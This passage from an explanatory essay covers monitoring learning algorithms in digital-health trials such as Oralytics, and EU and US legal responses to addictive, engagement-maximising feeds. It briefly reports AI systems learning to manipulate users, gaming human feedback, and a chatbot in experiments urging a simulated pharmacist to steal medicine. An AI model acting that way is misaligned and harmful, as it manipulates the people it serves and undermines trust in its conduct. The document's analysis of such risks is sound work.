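Sharing one model made learning less noisy. When Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial both ways, the choice made little practical difference, with average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds for a shared model and 69.4 for separate ones. They still concluded that sharing was worthwhile.

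The program went down twice, for two days each time, but the 23 people affected in November and the 24 affected in January still got messages from the schedules stored on their phones. Three other times, the program could not read its database and made random schedules instead. On eight days, data on one person's app use failed to arrive, and the program did not learn from the affected records.

This backup could send more messages to people who had stopped opening the app because they were tired of it. Someone who hadn't opened the app for more than two weeks would get an average of one message a day from the random part of the schedule, while people across the trial got about 0.7 a day.

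Late data can also leave the records incomplete. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a HeartSteps trial in which step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the program used estimates. The real counts later overwrote those estimates, and researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the program's decisions. A developer should keep both the estimates and the real counts.

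### What the alarms missed

The Oralytics team monitored what they call *algorithm fidelity*, the program's responsibility to protect participants and keep the data scientifically useful. They sorted problems into three levels:

- *Red* problems harm participants' experience or the data, such as far too many messages. They need fixing immediately.
- *Yellow* problems stop the program from learning or choosing properly, such as missing sensor data. Backups make them less urgent.
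- *Green* problems need recording so that researchers can allow for them later.

Staff caught one problem when their dashboard showed that very few participants had messages scheduled. The software that coordinated the system had not waited long enough for the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. The team fixed it the next business day.

The same group used similar alarms in MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. After staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day, a mismatch in the records caused one participant to get the decision meant for another. The team classed this as yellow, which seems reasonable when the decision is only whether to send a message. The same mix-up should be red in an app that writes about someone's moods or drug use.

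The checks for too many or too few messages detected no problems in either trial, but Gullapalli and colleagues later found a serious timing problem in Oralytics. In half-days when a person both got a message and brushed, the message came after the brushing 47.6% of the time. The app relied on the usual brushing times people gave at the start, but many people brushed at other times. A message can't improve a brushing session that has already happened, so the messages probably looked less effective than well-timed ones would have.

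None of the alarms described above would have detected this, because the software was working as its designers intended. In their 2026 guidelines, Trella and colleagues limit yellow problems to technical failures and exclude shifts in the data. These alarms would also miss a gradual change in what users want.

### What the program learned

Trella and colleagues tested whether the program had learned anything real by examining 16 situations that differed in time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and app use. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with messages that had no effect in that situation. If the program's estimates in the real trial differed substantially from the simulated ones, it had probably learned something.

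| Situation | What the program seemed to learn | Did the simulations support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent messages, app not opened the day before | A message helps | Yes |
| Morning, good brushing, more recent messages, app opened the day before | A message does not help | Yes |
| Morning, poor brushing, more recent messages, app not opened the day before | A message helps | No, chance produced the same pattern |

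In the third situation, the estimated benefit rose over the trial, and anyone watching a chart of it would probably have concluded that the program was learning. The second result may come partly from the design of the reward, which already included a penalty for messaging people who brush well and have had many messages.

The analysis shows that the program found some patterns, but not that it improved people's brushing. Everyone in the trial had the app, so there was no comparison group without it. The researchers left their main test, which compares brushing with and without a message, for a separate analysis and do not appear to have published the result.

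### The second phase

The team planned to start a second phase in spring 2025, but it began that November. *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, UCLA's registry entry for the trial, lists a target of 230 adults. After a two-week run-in, half get coaching through the app for 19 weeks, while the other half use the same kind of toothbrush without coaching. UCLA expects the study to finish in September 2027, and there are no results yet on whether people brush better.

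The registry entry describes a program that adapts the timing, frequency and content of messages. According to Gullapalli and colleagues, however, the app now sends a message at each decision time with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only when to deliver it:

message time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

With α = 1, if the program predicts that someone will brush at 8:00 with an uncertainty of 40 minutes, it sends the message at 7:20. If the uncertainty is two hours, it sends the message at 6:00.

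In early results from 20 people, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the half-days when they brushed. The times people had given themselves would have done so in 48.8%. This is a useful improvement, but in data from the first trial the learned times did worse for a participant with a very irregular routine. If Gullapalli and colleagues are right, the second phase can show whether the coaching as a whole works, but not whether learning when to stay silent helps.

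### A short monitoring plan

A developer could combine these lessons in a plan like the one below. The thresholds are examples, and each team should set its own before launch.

| What to log | What to compare it with | When to pause |
|---|---|---|
| The data as the program saw it, estimates for missing values, sending probabilities, random seeds and software versions | A replay of the same decisions | The replay gives different decisions |
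| Every message, with its time on the user's phone | Caps, quiet hours and users' own pauses | Any repeated breach |
| When the target behaviour happens | Message times | More than a third of messages arrive too late |
| Behaviour without messages | The same person before the app, and an untouched group | It falls clearly below both |
| Whether people regret using the app or feel pressured by it | An untouched group's answers about their phone use and health routines | Regret or pressure is 5 percentage points higher |
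| Distress and compulsive use among vulnerable users | Their own answers before the app | One serious case that messages may have caused |

A pause should stop the learned messages and cancel any already stored on phones. If a server fails, the app can reasonably fall back on random messages, but if the messages themselves may be doing harm, it should send none.

LowSalt4Life 2 is a good model for comparison groups. Its researchers compare the app with and without notifications, and after two months they randomly move half of the people who get notifications to the learning program (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth*). This separates the effect of notifications from the effect of the program's learning. A developer would also need a group without the app to measure the effect of the app itself.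 The same people should stay in that group for months, because rotating them would hide slow changes.

Group size determines which thresholds make sense. Suppose 10% of the untouched group and 15% of app users report feeling pressured. With 500 people in each group, that gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, but with 100 in each it is only about 1.1 times and could easily be chance. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 26 independent tests have a 74% chance of producing at least one. A team should use a stricter threshold for weekly tests or confirm a warning with new data.

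Averages can also hide vulnerable users, as in the chatbot experiments. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting the 25th percentile of users' average rewards alongside the overall mean. This helps identify people the program isn't helping, but it can miss people it harms, because someone who brushes their teeth perfectly out of anxiety would have one of the highest averages. Before people start, a developer should therefore ask them about relevant risks, such as compulsive exercise for a walking app. A clinician should also review individual cases.

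### Adding checks for changed preferences

The Oralytics team built their monitoring to protect a trial's validity. A program could pass all of the team's checks and still leave people dependent on prompts, so a developer who wants to detect changes in preferences or habits has to add other measurements.

Before sending its first message, the app should ask people which changes they want and which methods they would object to. It should then schedule whole periods without messages at random, because if it decided separately each time whether to send one, as HeartSteps did, a week without messages would almost never happen by chance. Oralytics could measure brushing before the app sends any messages, during the run-in of its second phase, and again during two weeks without messages at the end. If people brushed less in those two weeks than they did before the app, that would be a sign of dependence.

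Researchers should also put the opening questions to people who have paused or deleted the app. Those people may have left because they no longer need the messages or because they couldn't stand them, and the app's records would look the same either way.

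## Judging a deployed app from outside

A developer can read an app's logs and randomise its messages, but a regulator, judge or auditor starts with what any user can see, such as an endless feed, and has to make the company hand over the rest. This may be why much of the law on addictive apps deals with visible features, although what an app learns to do depends mainly on its reward.

### Findings against TikTok and Meta

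The European Commission, the EU's executive, relies mainly on the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the "systemic risks" of their services (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). Article 34 doesn't mention addictive design, but DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) argues that the article covers it. The risks listed in Article 34 include harm to users' well-being, and Recital 83, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, mentions interfaces that may stimulate "behavioural addictions".

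Three preliminary findings from 2026 rest on this law.

| Date | Service | What the Commission objects to | What it wants changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender | Infinite scroll switched off over time, effective screen-time breaks, an adapted recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay | Both features switched off |
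| 6 November | TikTok | A "rabbit hole" effect in the "For You" feed | The feed itself |

In February, the Commission argued that TikTok's constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported 2025 revenue target. For Meta, the maximum is $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

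These findings set out the Commission's case, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. They are not rulings, despite headlines such as Moon's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (2026). Cecilia Isola, a researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, points to earlier cases that took a year or more.

The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess and reduce the risks of its design (Verfassungsblog, 2026), so it doesn't have to prove that the app made anyone addicted. In February it said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already has these figures, so the Commission can ask what the company did about them.

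The DSA also gives outsiders some access. The Commission can demand internal documents, inspect a company's premises, and require an explanation of how its recommender works and how the company tested it. The largest platforms have to pay for a yearly independent audit, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. Most health apps and small chatbot companies have too few users for these rules to apply.

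The November finding deals most directly with the learning system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

But the same description fits any working recommender. A girl who watches more and more sad videos may be developing a new interest, or the feed may be getting better at finding one she already had. The Commission doesn't need to settle which, because a stream of such videos could harm her either way, but the choice of remedy depends on it. If the feed only follows existing interests, limiting how often it repeats certain topics might be enough. If it also creates interests because they bring people back, the same reward could lead it to topics that nobody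 has thought to limit.

### A right to switch features off

In autumn 2026, the Commission proposed two laws that address addictive design by name, the KIDS Act for children and the Digital Fairness Act for consumers generally. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Neither proposal is law yet. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

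The Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples in Article 17. Press reports on the draft, summarised by 张 (2026) in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, add notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and describe the AI interactions as simulated relationships that encourage people to keep talking.

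Users can see all of these features, but not the objective behind them. If someone turns off autoplay in a feed that learns from watch time, the next video no longer starts by itself, but the recommender still picks the video most likely to keep her watching. Similarly, if a companion chatbot's displays of affection are switched off, it could learn another way to prolong a conversation.

Other parts of the proposal might apply to the objective. "Reasonably foreseen" could cover a ranking system if the company's own tests showed that it encouraged compulsive use and a court accepted ranking as a "feature". Article 10 would forbid companies from operating an interface in a way likely to manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note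 that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". Together, these provisions could apply to a feed that distorts people's decisions about whether to keep scrolling, even if they buy nothing, though no court has tested this reading.

The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves and could become as tiresome as cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in.

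Off switches can help people who know they have a problem, as the optional phone limits did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But those people had help choosing their limits, and few companies would give their users that much encouragement.

The proposal would also let authorities take more account of a consumer's circumstances when judging whether a practice is unfair. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that anyone can become vulnerable, whatever their age or health. But the wording requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A shopping app could easily learn that someone taps more alerts when she is tired, but ordinary tiredness would probably not meet that requirement.

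Commercial health apps would probably fall under these rules too, because the proposal covers all traders who deal with consumers. A walking app might have to let users switch off streaks while keeping its reminders. The proposal would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The AI trainer that keeps nudging Diana when she is tired until she exercises could break this rule, even if she is grateful afterwards.

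### The AI Act and significant harm

The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
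- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it has the same threshold of significant harm.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, says these rules apply only in "high-risk" sectors such as healthcare and education. That looks like a mistake, because Article 5 applies to AI systems in any sector, including video feeds, and the Act regulates high-risk systems separately. The centre is right that the Act doesn't define manipulation.

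The threshold of significant harm excludes many cases. A chatbot that encourages a pharmacist to steal medicine, as one did in the experiments with simulated users, could clearly meet it. An app whose alerts take up ten unwanted minutes of each user's day probably would not, although across 10 million users that adds up to about 1.7 million hours a day. The Act does mention harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could try to argue that the combined time is significant harm. The DSA suits such cases better because it covers risks across a whole service.

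The developers of a bandit that learned to send alerts to lonely people could also argue that they didn't use this technique "purposefully", because they never chose it. But according to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that the ban can cover techniques a system learned by itself, for instance by gaming human feedback during training. This matters because most of the manipulation that researchers worry about is manipulation these systems would learn by themselves.

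The preamble exempts medical treatment, such as psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, if it meets legal and medical standards, including those on consent. A physiotherapy app that a clinic prescribes should qualify, but it is less clear whether a wellness app from an app store would.

### Verdicts in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so lawsuits supply much of the pressure there. 张 reports that in March 2026, a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for psychological harm to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. She had used social media since childhood, and for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager. Her lawyers attacked the design of the services and produced a record of a 2015 discussion at Meta about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep more of them as users.

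Courts can force companies to disclose documents like this one, which an outside researcher would probably never see otherwise. But they are better evidence of what a company wanted than of what its system did. K.G.M. also blamed beauty filters for her distress, so the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from learned recommendations.

A larger case in New Mexico shows how reluctant a court can be to order changes to an algorithm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta liable for endangering children, partly by exposing them to predators, and the company was facing $375 million in damages. On 6 August, a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *Meta ordered to pay US state $567 mln to abate 'public nuisance'*) for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

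*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the order also requires five years of safety measures for teenagers, including better ways to identify children under 13. The state had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (The Piñon Post, 2026) reports that the judge did not order any, because he thought that doing so could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and with Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta's feed can therefore keep learning from the same reward, although the company may have to pay nearly $1 billion in total.

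California's legislature took a more direct approach in a 2024 law, SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The law defines an addictive feed as, roughly, one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. This definition covers personalisation itself, unlike a list of features, but it doesn't distinguish between the rewards a feed might learn to maximise. A feed that learns which posts a teenager is glad to have read therefore counts as addictive. The définition excludes an endless feed of the most popular videos if it is identical for everyone. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has challenged the law as a restriction on speech.

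The free-speech objection is that choosing what to show people is editing, as it is when a newspaper chooses stories, so the government should not dictate how a feed ranks posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange posts according to their own standards. It did not decide whether this holds for an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A platform has a weaker claim to be expressing an editor's views if its feed is trained purely to maximise watch time, although users also have an interest in receiving the posts the feed selects.

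A rule against a particular reward is harder to defend on these grounds than it looks. If a state banned ranking by predicted watch time, companies would have to rank posts another way, which would change what people see. Rules that require companies to keep records or offer a choice of feeds interfere less with speech, although companies may object to those too.

### Does the design cause the harm?

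Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at the think tank ITIF, objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that the features in the Digital Fairness Act cause addiction (ITIF, 2026). He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television.

He is right that the evidence about individual features is thin. Allcott and colleagues, for example, measured phone habits as a whole, not the effects of particular features. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published *Addictive online design* (2026) on the same day as the proposal. It covers gaps and points of debate, as well as common features and the psychology behind them.

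Still, a consumer law doesn't need to rest on a medical diagnosis. Governments ban misleading advertisements, for example, without showing that they make anyone ill. People can reasonably want protection from spending two hours on something they meant to do for ten minutes. The comparison with books also overlooks that an app can learn what keeps each user engaged and adjust what it shows them, while a novel's text is fixed. Grady's point about vagueness is harder to answer, because to enforce a law against "excessive" use, regulators would have to distinguish excess from enthusiasm, and they can't do that by counting hours.

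Courts have looser standards of causation than scientists do. The New Mexico judge found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis among the state's young people. That finding may justify making the company pay for treatment, but it doesn't identify which part of the product to change.

### Two sets of rules for the same experiment

Suppose a university and a shoe company each use the same bandit to send messages that get people to walk more. The university team would normally need approval from an ethics board. It would have to tell participants about the study's purpose and risks, get their consent and let them leave at any time. The board could ask how the team will respond if someone starts to exercise compulsively.

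US federal rules on human research cover federally funded studies, and most universities apply similar standards to other studies. A company that funds its own product test is usually outside these rules. It can often rely on its terms of service for consent, and it has no general duty to publish the results. Privacy and consumer law still apply, but they don't require an independent person to judge in advance whether the experiment is a good idea.

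For a week in 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their own posts would change. Their posts did change, very slightly. None of these people had specifically agreed to take part. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal that published the results later expressed concern about the lack of consent.

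A company could reserve review for tests that aim to change people's behaviour over several weeks, or that involve people who are likely to be vulnerable. Companies can fairly object that reviewing every test would be impractical, since large companies run thousands a year and most involve matters like the colour of a button. They can also fairly point out that they could release a change to everyone without a test, which would need no more approval and would teach them less. Meta's week-long tests of companion chatbots, which it judged by how much people used the chatbots, would be a sensible place to start.

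### Records that would tell shaping from service

Without a company's help, outsiders can create test accounts to see what a feed recommends, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. These methods show what people receive, but to find out whether it changed them, an auditor needs records that only the company can keep.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
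|---|---|
| The reward, the period it covers, and the measures used to choose between versions | Whether the company gains if users change |
| Some randomly chosen items or messages, with their probabilities | Whether users respond differently or the system just guesses better |
| Results for a randomly chosen group without personalisation, over months | What would have happened anyway |
| Behaviour after a feature is withdrawn | Whether its effect lasts |
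| What users wanted at the start and want now, including those who left | Whether they welcome the change |
| Separate results for heavy and vulnerable users | Whether a good average hides serious harm |

The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. People who choose that feed probably differed from other users to begin with, so they can't replace the randomly chosen group.

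An invented example shows how an auditor could use these records. A video app turns autoplay on by default for half of its new users and off for the other half. After three months, the first half watch 60 minutes a day and the second half watch 45. Only 8% of the first half have turned autoplay off, and only 12% of the second half have turned it on. Most people have kept the default, so the company can't cite the 92% who left autoplay on as proof that people want it.

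The app then removes autoplay for everyone. The first half now watch for 52 minutes and the second half still watch for 45. Of the original 15-minute gap, 8 minutes depended on autoplay and 7 remain without it. Those 7 minutes may come from a new habit or taste, or from better recommendations, since the app has seen more of what the first half like. Showing both halves the same fixed set of videos would help separate these explanations. If the first half still watch more, the auditor can ask them whether they are glad that they do.

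Many of these records are sensitive, especially those about distress, so an auditor could write the analysis and watch the company run it on its own computers instead of taking copies. The auditor should also get a list of every experiment the company has run, including those it abandoned, so that the company can't hand over only the flattering ones.
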